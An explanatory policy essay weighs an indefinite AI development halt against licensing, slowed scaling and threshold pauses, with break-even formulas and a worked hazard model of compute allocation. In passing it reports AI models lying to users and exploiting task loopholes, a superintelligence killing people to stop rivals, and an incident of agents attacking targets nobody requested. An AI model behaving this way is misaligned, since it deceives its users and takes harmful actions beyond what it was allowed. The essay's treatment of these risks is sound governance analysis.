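# A Full Halt to AI Development Compared with Licensing, Slower Scaling and Threshold Pauses: The Expected-Value Case

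## A full halt and its graded alternatives

A full halt to AI development is a proposed policy under which governments would enforce an indefinite ban on building AI more capable than today's. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Others who take the danger seriously prefer a graded regime, which would let development continue under limits. The main kinds are licensing, slower scaling and threshold pauses. Critics of the full halt hold that such rules would remove most of the danger while sacrificing far less.

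The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train them on many thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the amount of arithmetic the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, meaning that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. A policy's residual risk is the probability of catastrophe once the policy is in force.

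Expected value gives a way to compare the policies: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Let *r* be the residual risk under a policy, *L* the loss if catastrophe happens, and *C* everything else the policy costs, such as medicines that arrive later. The expected loss is then *rL* + *C*, and a full halt does better than a graded regime only if

(*r*\_graded − *r*\_halt) × *L* > *C*\_halt − *C*\_graded.

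Suppose, with invented figures, that unregulated development carries a 20% risk, a graded regime cuts it to 4% and a halt cuts it to 1%. The graded regime removes 16 percentage points of risk, so the case for a full halt depends on the value of removing three more. That value may still be large when *L* includes the life of everyone on Earth.

### Why some researchers want to stop

The argument starts from how developers make AI. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights until the model performs well, rather than engineers writing its behaviour line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust the weights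 by hand to give it a particular goal. They add that users can still craft inputs that get around existing models' safeguards, and that these models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this.

Those faults are well documented, but the step from them to extinction is an inference. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, the usual engineering method of building something, watching it break and repairing it will not work for the most serious failures. A superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of something else it was doing.

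The other half of the argument concerns time. Alignment research is young, and capabilities could rise much faster once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that this was starting to happen across the industry. Some developers hope to speed up alignment research in the same way, by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, that stronger ones bring the danger closer, and that the plan works only if the AI doing the research is aligned or under reliable control.

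Arguments for a halt rest on different levels of certainty about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", but within that condition they hardly hedge. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Book Review*, agreed with them after adding the word "probably". Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since societies impose strict controls on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who is nearly certain that any continued development would lead to extinction has little reason to weigh a halt's drawbacks. The 10% premise is easier to accept, but anyone relying on it has to ask how much of that risk a less restrictive rule would remove.

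Yudkowsky and Soares think a less restrictive rule would remove little of the risk. They argue against threshold pauses in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on their book's website, saying that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. Engineers cannot predict a new model's specific capabilities before they run it, and AI might learn to automate AI research inside a laboratory with no visible accident beforehand. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, a government has to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who can train one, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

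Yudkowsky and Soares object that an approving body, whether it licenses companies or runs a joint international project, would not know how to build superintelligence safely either. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they compare such a project to a collaboration of alchemists, who can no more make gold together than alone. They also doubt that officials would keep saying no for decades while scientists promised cures for cancer. Their examples are the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 after three delays, and the Chernobyl reactor test of the same year, which operators carried out after three earlier attempts. Two disasters chosen because they resemble this situation show that pressure to proceed exists, but not how often regulators yield to it.

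Advocates of a halt agree less about slower development. Scher and colleagues allow that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might also not be enough. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that any result short of an effective treaty shutting AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

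### What a full halt stops and what it leaves running

Since nobody knows how close current methods are to superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that preventing it "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Scher and colleagues turn this into an agreement under which states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that makes frontier AI more capable or helps people evade the agreement. The training limit is below the present frontier. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that much compute.

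The halt includes a research ban because a limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could stay under the same limit and build what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. A training cap without a research ban is therefore a form of slowed scaling. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model, so that companies could not keep improving the models they already have.

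Much of today's AI use would continue. Companies could run existing models such as ChatGPT on chips that inspectors monitor. Under the book's draft treaty, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking, while runs between that figure and the limit would need notice and approval. The treaty's governing council could also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, even above the limit. In his 2023 essay for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky considered only one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology, and said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. The breadth of the medical exemption affects how many people would die because a halt delayed treatments.

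A halt with no end date need not be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of decades, and they favour building smarter-than-human AI eventually, perhaps after enhancing the intelligence of adult humans. They also accept that a monitoring regime cannot last for ever. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solved alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Nobody can say in advance when those conditions would be met.

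### Licensing, slowed scaling and threshold pauses

Licensing requires a developer to get an authority's approval before it trains or deploys a frontier model. It is usually compared to the regulation of medicines. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a suggestion by the researcher David Manheim for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency would fast-track small models and test frontier models for signs of danger, for instance by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, bases its proposal on aircraft regulation. Frontier systems would have to pass technical testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short.

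Slower scaling, or pacing, slows capability gains without stopping them. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. A government could do this by capping the compute available for research or requiring a wait between models. Anthropic adopted its own wait in November 2026. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

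A threshold pause begins only when a model reaches a stated capability or fails a stated safety test. In the second edition of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI voluntarily commits to halt further development at a "Critical" level of AI self-improvement until it has specified adequate safeguards. A law could also base the trigger on a single measurement, for example by ordering a stop once AI agents succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months.

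These tools combine easily with one another, and even with a halt. The book's draft treaty, for example, includes a licensing system for mid-sized training runs and lets its agency pause a run that shows worrying behaviour. A full halt differs from a strict graded regime because it bars developers from building systems more capable than any that exist, while a graded regime allows this if they meet the conditions.

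### One company, one country or a treaty

Any of these policies can apply to one company, one country or the whole world, and much of the argument about feasibility comes from confusing the three. What an actor gains by halting alone depends on its lead time over its nearest rival. If the leading company halts alone, the frontier stops advancing only until a competitor catches up, and the company then has less influence over what happens next.

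The same holds between countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the rule elsewhere, they expected the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Building the Pause Button*, does not expect any country to halt alone, because that country would bear the economic and geopolitical losses while everyone shared the safety benefit.

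For these reasons, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI development. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition, bring in nearly every other state, and use sanctions or stronger measures against any that continue development. The main advocates of a full halt mean a treaty of this kind. Objections to one company or country halting alone may be sound without applying to such a treaty.

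### Where the dispute stood in early December 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (reported in Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for a slowdown at that point. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi endorsed the request and described it as preparation for later coordination.

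Amodei went further in September. He cited the speed of recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

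TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said Amodei was right, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke in favour of slowing down. President Trump rejected the idea, saying the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. China's foreign ministry called the campaign fearmongering. The two governments that a halt treaty would need most therefore both opposed a much milder proposal.

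On 30 November Amodei published a second essay outlining legislation. Its five principles would require frontier companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host outside evaluators permanently. The law would also limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported the next day that the proposals got a cool reception outside Anthropic.

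In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. The first reason is an argument against a halt by democracies alone. It has much less force against a treaty that also binds China, where the objection has to be that such a treaty cannot be achieved or enforced. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not yet exist. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* directly contradicts the third reason. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

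## The case for graded regimes, premise by premise

Critics who take the danger from AI seriously but oppose a full halt rest their case on five premises:

1. Graded regimes remove most of the risk that a halt would remove.
2. A halt costs much more in forgone benefits, such as new medicines and economic growth.
3. A halt displaces development to less cautious companies and countries.
4. A halt is costly and dangerous to enforce.
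5. If a graded regime turns out to be too weak, governments can tighten it later.

They conclude that a graded regime has the higher expected value, even if the risk of catastrophe is substantial. The argument can hold without one of its premises. Someone who expects a treaty to bind every country can drop the claim about displacement and still think a halt gives up too much. The claim that graded regimes remove most of the risk is harder to drop, because without it the losses from a halt have to outweigh a large difference in the chance of extinction.

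### Where the argument comes from

Much of the argument appears in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. He was defending an idea from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published shortly before by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A responsible scaling policy is a threshold pause that a developer imposes on itself. The developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would have to stop deploying or scaling up its models until those measures improved.

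Christiano did not think developers were ready for very powerful AI. He wrote that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately, and that a lasting global pause that also covered some hardware production would reduce risk more than scaling policies could. But he thought such a pause would have major drawbacks, and that governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. He argued that scaling policies "can get most of the benefit". He was less sure that a pause confined to the West would help at all, because it might push development into places with looser rules and allow faster catch-up growth later, once more hardware had accumulated.

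Christiano also estimated that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected strong signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before any catastrophe. Realistic safety requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause when their protections were clearly inadequate. Neither he nor METR expected companies to do this reliably by choice, so both also wanted regulation. Even a tenfold cut could leave private companies imposing a 1% risk of extinction, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably refuse to call that responsible.

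In the discussion under the post, one commenter called Christiano's tenfold figure "wild". The commenter thought the outcome depended mostly on how hard alignment is, and that a pause of a few years would help only if that happened to be enough extra time to solve it. Christiano answered that a very good policy would force a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. He was also assuming international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to take part. The commenter, who had guessed that strong regulation would divide the risk by 1.15, raised the guess to about 1.25. That would remove a fifth of the risk, compared with nine-tenths under Christiano's estimate.

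Both numbers are guesses, and Christiano's is for a regime far stricter than anything in force in 2023. He thought this regime would take significantly less political will than a global moratorium, but accepted that this was debatable. A fair comparison would set his figure against an equally well-run halt, not one that half the world ignores.

Joe Carlsmith weighs the same choice at greater length in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back superintelligence for several years while it learned how to make it safe. Given the world as it is, he supports serious effort towards restraint, including ambitious agreements between rival states. He worries mainly that international restraint could concentrate power dangerously and give up ground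 to authoritarian governments.

Carlsmith's preferred design resembles a scaling policy extended to whole countries. Limits would apply again at each new level of capability, and developers would have a workable way to meet the standard for the next one. He thinks a regime that could halt development but had no way to approve it would be a significant policy mistake, though it might still be worth having if further progress were dangerous enough. He also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious error, and doubts that anyone could enforce such a decision. He therefore criticises an indefinite halt, but he favours much more restraint than exists now. He accepts that the downsides of every available form of restraint could eventually outweigh the benefits, even while a significant risk of misalignment remained.

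Amodei is less favourable to stopping than either of them. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it very small. If he is right, a halt would reduce the risk only slightly more than a graded regime that enforces those choices.

### When a halt has the higher expected value

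To compare the regimes, let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody restrains AI development. Let *r* now stand for the share of that risk a regime removes, so that its residual risk is *p*(1 − *r*). Give a good outcome reached without any restraint a value of 1, and a catastrophe a value of 0. Finally, let *c* be what the regime costs, as a fraction of the value of a good outcome. The expected value of a regime is then 1 − *p*(1 − *r*) − *c*, and the halt wins if and only if

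*p*(*r*\_halt − *r*\_graded) > *c*\_halt − *c*\_graded.

The left side is the extra safety a halt provides, and the right side is its extra cost. This is the inequality from the opening section divided by the loss from catastrophe. Provided the halt removes the larger share of risk, dividing again gives the break-even probability, above which the halt is the better choice:

*p*\* = (*c*\_halt − *c*\_graded) / (*r*\_halt − *r*\_graded).

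To use invented figures, suppose a halt removes 95% of the risk and gives up a tenth of the value of a good outcome, while a graded regime removes 60% and gives up a fiftieth. The break-even probability is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.60), or about 23%. If the graded regime removes 80% of the risk instead, the denominator falls to 0.15 and the break-even probability rises to about 53%. Someone who puts the unrestrained risk at 40% should favour the halt in the first case and the graded regime in the second.

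The formula subtracts the value lost to a regime, *c*, even in worlds where catastrophe happens anyway. Subtracting it only in worlds that avoid catastrophe would be more exact, and would make the expected value (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))(1 − *c*). With these figures, the break-even points would still be about 23% and 53%.

The break-even probability is very sensitive to the share of risk the graded regime removes, because its denominator is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Under Christiano's tenfold reduction, *r*\_graded is 0.9. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even would be 160%, so the graded regime would be better however likely catastrophe was. Even a halt that removed all the risk would be better only if *p* were above 80%.

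The commenter's guess gives an *r*\_graded of 0.2 and a break-even of about 11%, but only if the halt still removes 95%. The commenter doubted that a few years of extra work would solve alignment, and that doubt applies equally to a halt of the same length. In 2023 the same person forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk only from about 60% to about 50%, but withdrew that forecast in March 2026. Pessimism about alignment supports a halt over a graded regime only if the halt would last much longer, or if the time would be spent on something other than the research that seems hopeless.

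Each premise changes one or more of the four quantities. Forgone benefits and enforcement raise *c*\_halt. Displacement lowers *r*\_halt, since a model built in a less careful country can be just as deadly, and it may raise *c*\_halt if the country that stops loses power to its rivals. The chance to tighten a weak regime later raises *r*\_graded. The size of *c* also depends on whose lives count, because a twenty-year delay is a large loss to people who would die during it but tiny when measured against all the generations that might follow.

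### What the inequality leaves out

The formula compares regimes already in force, so it leaves out the chance that a campaign for either one would succeed. With the first set of invented figures and an unrestrained risk of 40%, the halt is worth 0.28 more than having no rules, and the graded regime 0.22 more. But if campaigning gives the halt a 10% chance of adoption and the graded regime a 50% chance, the expected gains are 0.028 for the halt and 0.11 for the graded regime. Campaigning for the halt would have the higher expected gain only if its chance of adoption were at least about four-fifths of the graded regime's.

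Some advocates of a halt think this reasoning has done harm. Leahy and Gabe, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe meeting investors, politicians and AI safety researchers who believe that a stop would be great but infeasible, and who therefore promote milder policies and keep quiet about the stop for tactical reasons. If enough people do this, politicians never learn how much support a stop has, and it remains unlikely partly because everyone assumes it is. In the discussion under Christiano's post, another commenter distinguished two reasons for opposing a pause. One is that it would be badly executed and do harm, which is an argument about the policy. The other is only that a pause is unlikely to happen, which is a prediction that silence helps make true.

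Feasibility is a problem for graded regimes as well. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, favours pacing over a pause, but complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how a government would implement it. An estimate of *r*\_graded is of little use until someone specifies the regime.

The formula also treats the two policies as separate choices, when each can make the other more or less likely. Christiano expected scaling policies to make regulation easier by giving officials working procedures and evidence about what companies could do. A policy with honest tests would also become a halt if the tests went badly, so part of a good graded regime's value comes from the halt it can trigger. Some people who replied to his post argued instead that a policy with "responsible" in its name would persuade the public that continuing was safe and so weaken the demand for anything stricter.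 An attempt at a halt can also backfire. Carlsmith mentions the danger that badly judged restraint would provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

The inequality also has no term for how long a halt lasts. A comment on the LessWrong post *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff* explains why this matters. A controlled takeoff is a plan to slow the whole passage from present AI to superintelligence. If governments instead impose a shutdown before AI is much use for alignment research, and also ban a good deal of safety work, the shutdown may end some years later. A new leader could abandon it, the balance of power could shift, or hidden data centres could become too easy to build. Developers might then rush through the remaining steps at much the same risk as before. In that case *r*\_halt would be close to zero, whatever the halt had achieved while it lasted. Leicht similarly calls it a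 blunder to stop AI progress and resume it later in a worse position.

Matthew Barnett worried about the opposite outcome in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but saw a considerable chance that society would drift into an indefinite ban. His comparisons included bans affecting human genomes, which he thought societies might never lift unless they became impossible to enforce. If a temporary halt became permanent by inertia, the losses would include every benefit safe superintelligence could have brought, and *c*\_halt would be far above the 0.10 in the example. A single figure for "a halt" therefore combines short halts, which may remove little risk, with an endless one that may forfeit large benefits.

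### How advocates of a halt reply

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the claim that graded regimes remove most of the risk, arguing that no regulator would know where the danger begins.

Lifland (2026) offers a more moderate version in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the AI Futures Project the day after Amodei's essay. Lifland supports several of Amodei's proposals, including independent testing and evaluators inside companies. But he thinks that reducing the risk to "very small" would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could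 without losing. His proposal uses a halt as the first step towards a graded regime, an option that is left out when the two are treated as alternatives.

On forgone benefits, advocates of a halt reply that it would postpone most of them, while an extinction would destroy them all.

Advocates of a full halt answer the worry about displacement by proposing a worldwide treaty. The worry also applies to graded regimes, since any rule that slows American companies gives Chinese ones time to catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage may not last through a very long halt, so the argument supports moderate delays better than indefinite ones.

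On enforcement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that states have made enormous sacrifices to meet lesser threats. Their example, which Carlsmith repeats with approval, is the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised at least 60 million people. The war shows that societies can make an effort on that scale, but the Allies were fighting an enemy already at war with them, so it gives little evidence about whether states would do the same in response to a forecast.

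One objection to starting with a weak regime and tightening it later is that the first serious failure may be unrecoverable. Even without such a failure, governments might lose the power to act. *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper, examines events and changes in AI development that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI even if they wanted to. A supporter of graded regimes can accept this and still oppose a halt, provided that governments start building the means to stop development later. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and considers it one of the strongest parts of the case for restraint. The two sides would then disagree about whether officials would use those means in time.

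### Those who reject graded regimes too

Another group of critics opposes both options. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that "this is becoming a panic", and suggested that people were exaggerating the danger. By a similar inequality, a graded regime beats having no rules only if *p* × *r*\_graded is greater than *c*\_graded, which in the first invented example means an unrestrained risk above about 3%. On these figures, someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely than that has no reason to accept even the milder policy.

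Sacks also objects that the rules would harm competition. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb. Sacks argued that they would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen respond that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards.

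The suspicion about motives has some basis. Amodei runs a frontier company, and Carlsmith works for it. Holden Karnofsky, another early supporter of scaling policies, disclosed in *We're not ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The technology analyst Ben Thompson accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere, but adds in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that a slower pace would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. A company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer, so these interests are a reason to examine how a rule is written, but they are not evidence about the size of the risk.

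Some people who want to stop AI development also warn of regulatory capture. One reply to Christiano's post argued that scaling policies "support regulatory capture" because they create an appearance of safety and let companies keep building larger models under a risk framework they designed themselves. This critic fears that large companies will find the rules too easy, whereas Sacks fears that small companies won't be able to afford to follow them. If either objection is sound, graded regimes are worse than their supporters claim, because *c*\_graded is higher or *r*\_graded is lower. Either change lowers the break-even probability in the comparison with a halt. The capture argument therefore strengthens the case for a full halt, unless the person making it also believes, as Sacks does, that the danger is small.

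## How delay lowers risk in a worked model

The break-even comparison depends on the share of risk a graded regime removes and the share a halt removes, and people mostly guess both. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) derives figures of this kind from explicit assumptions. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote equations for how an AI laboratory divides its compute, how safety research builds up, and how the danger depends on both. The inputs are judgements rather than measurements, but the equations show what someone has to believe for delay to help, and how much of a halt's benefit a shorter delay could provide.

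### Compute, knowledge and danger

The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone called the Automated Coder, and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One laboratory splits its compute between serving customers, capability research (making stronger models) and safety research. With no regulation, which Gan calls full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months under every policy.

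Capability research goes faster with more compute, but with diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. It also goes faster as the AI models improve, because they do much of the research. By the end of the period, the same amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the danger from every later model. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves that danger. Safety productivity is the amount a month of research adds to *S*. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since developers learn some things by studying models in use. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so moving all compute into safety research speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.7.

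The hazard is the chance per month of catastrophe, here a loss of control, given that it has not happened already:

hazard = [state hazard + step hazard × pace] × *e*^(−*S*).

State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. The longer people use such a model, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger that comes with each gain in capability, because nobody has yet studied the stronger model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014. Both hazards rise as models become more capable, and safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.

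The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

### Why slowing down is not enough

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory takes ten months to get from one level of capability to the next. The state hazard is 0.01 a month, and the step hazard for the whole gain is 0.10. The cumulative hazard is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, a probability of about 18%. If the laboratory takes twenty months instead, the state hazard adds up to 0.20, while the step hazard stays at 0.10 because the capability gain is the same. The cumulative hazard rises to 0.30 and the probability to about 26%, so slowing down alone increases the risk. Slowing down lowers the risk only if the laboratory learns enough in the extra time. If safety research halved both hazards in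 the twenty-month case, for instance, the cumulative hazard would be 0.15 and the probability about 14%.

Economists have used the same reasoning to argue for faster growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) pointed out that acceleration shortens the time a civilisation spends at each level of technology. The 2025 version argues that stagnation is not safe once a risky technology exists, and that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. Technology in their model advances along a single line, so stopping growth also delays technical solutions to the danger. In Gan's model, safety knowledge can grow while capability stands still, but a halt only gets this benefit if safety research continues.

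Pausing for one more month lowers risk by the knowledge learned in that month multiplied by all the hazard still ahead, and raises it by a month of state hazard from the current model. At the start of Gan's scenario, the reduction is about 0.119 and the increase about 0.002, so the pause would still lower overall risk if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive. Near the end, the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains to be reduced, so after about month 16 of the 18, a pause with the usual safety effort raises overall risk.

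The AI Futures Project argues that time is more valuable late in the takeoff, because smarter AIs can help with alignment. Gan tested this for a twelve-month pause that moves capability researchers' compute into safety work. Even if safety productivity triples over the takeoff, the best time to pause is still the start. Waiting helps noticeably only if half the early knowledge also stops being useful by the end. The best start then moves to about month 9, and the pause cuts the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45. These results favour acting early only if lessons from weaker models mostly carry over to stronger ones.

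### What a limited delay achieves

For the main scenario, Gan uses judgements that the AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example". At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. A regime of strict risk assessment would cut that to about 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a twelve-month pause at the start, and works out how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. At this fitted productivity, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. About three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months.

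A regulator in the model promises to keep the hazard at or below about 0.049 a month and to delay no level of capability by more than twelve months. The limit on delay represents a rival who could catch up within a year.

A policy Gan calls "learn, then replay" can keep both promises. The laboratory first stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety. It then follows the full-speed path at a later date, which takes a smaller share of its compute because total compute has grown in the meantime. After a year's delay, capability research that would originally have taken half the compute takes one-eighth, which leaves much more for safety and customers.

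At the fitted productivity, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss to customers starts with a learning phase of 7.5 months of safety research. During the replay, capability research gets 21% of compute, safety research 40% and customers 39%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half of the value over the first two years, because they get nothing during the learning phase.

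The regulator does not know how productive safety research really is when it sets the rule, so a stricter version of the policy devotes a full year to learning and then puts all spare compute into safety. Both promises hold as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At that minimum, the remaining risk is 8% and customers lose 13% of five-year services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If productivity matches the fitted value, the remaining risk is 2%.

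If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no rule can meet both the hazard limit and the limit on delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the permitted limit, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research at the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. Development may last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay, and 17.2 divided by 30 is 0.57. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

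Risk can also be reduced without delay and with much less sacrifice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving compute from customers to safety research while capability research continues as before. Safety's share of all compute starts above a third and falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. This cuts an initial risk of 75% to 51%, or one of 25% to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of their services during the takeoff period, or less than 0.4% of their services over five years. Much of the remaining reduction under "learn, then replay" therefore comes from the delay and the larger safety effort it allows.

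Delay can raise the probability of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. One proposal from the AI Futures Project, compute floors, reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. In Gan's version, capability research gets only 7.7% of compute and the takeoff takes 30 months. With zero safety productivity, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another proposal lets laboratories use only older models for their research. With a lag of 21 months, it raises the probability by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late in the takeoff, when state hazard is highest.

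Zero productivity is an extreme case. At a quarter of the fitted value, compute floors still cut the risk by about 15 points if the full-speed risk is held at 75%. Under the same conditions, the hazard limit raises the risk by 20 points because it slows development so much that the laboratory spends years with dangerous models. A low monthly limit can therefore allow a high total risk if development takes long enough.

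### What a permanent freeze would add

Gan does not calculate the risk under a permanent halt, but the equations make this possible. The following calculation is the present author's own. Suppose capability stops for good at the start of the takeoff period, while safety research continues. There is no step hazard, because nobody builds a stronger model. The state hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as researchers learn more. Added up over all future months, it comes to

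*H* = 0.00235 / (safety productivity).

With safety research at its usual share of compute, the productivity is 0.0861 a month, so *H* is 0.027 and the probability of catastrophe is about 2.7%. With all compute in safety research, learning is 2.7 times as fast and the probability is about 1%. If all compute went to customers, the only learning would be the kind that needs no dedicated compute, and the probability under the freeze would be about 5%.

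A freeze with continued safety research therefore lowers the risk from 75% to between 1% and 3%, a reduction of 72 to 74 points. The "learn, then replay" policy that sacrifices the least lowers it by 67 points, over 90% as much. In the break-even formula, this graded policy removes about 89% of the initial risk and the freeze removes 96% to 99%. At an initial risk of 75%, the freeze is better only if the extra value it sacrifices is less than 5% to 7% of the value of a good outcome.

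The freeze sacrifices much more value in this model. By the same calculation, if safety research kept its 5% share and customers could use all the rest, they would still lose about half the value of the services over five years, because the models would never improve. The loss would keep growing after that. Some of this loss might be worth accepting to save billions of lives, but here the freeze adds only a few more points of safety.

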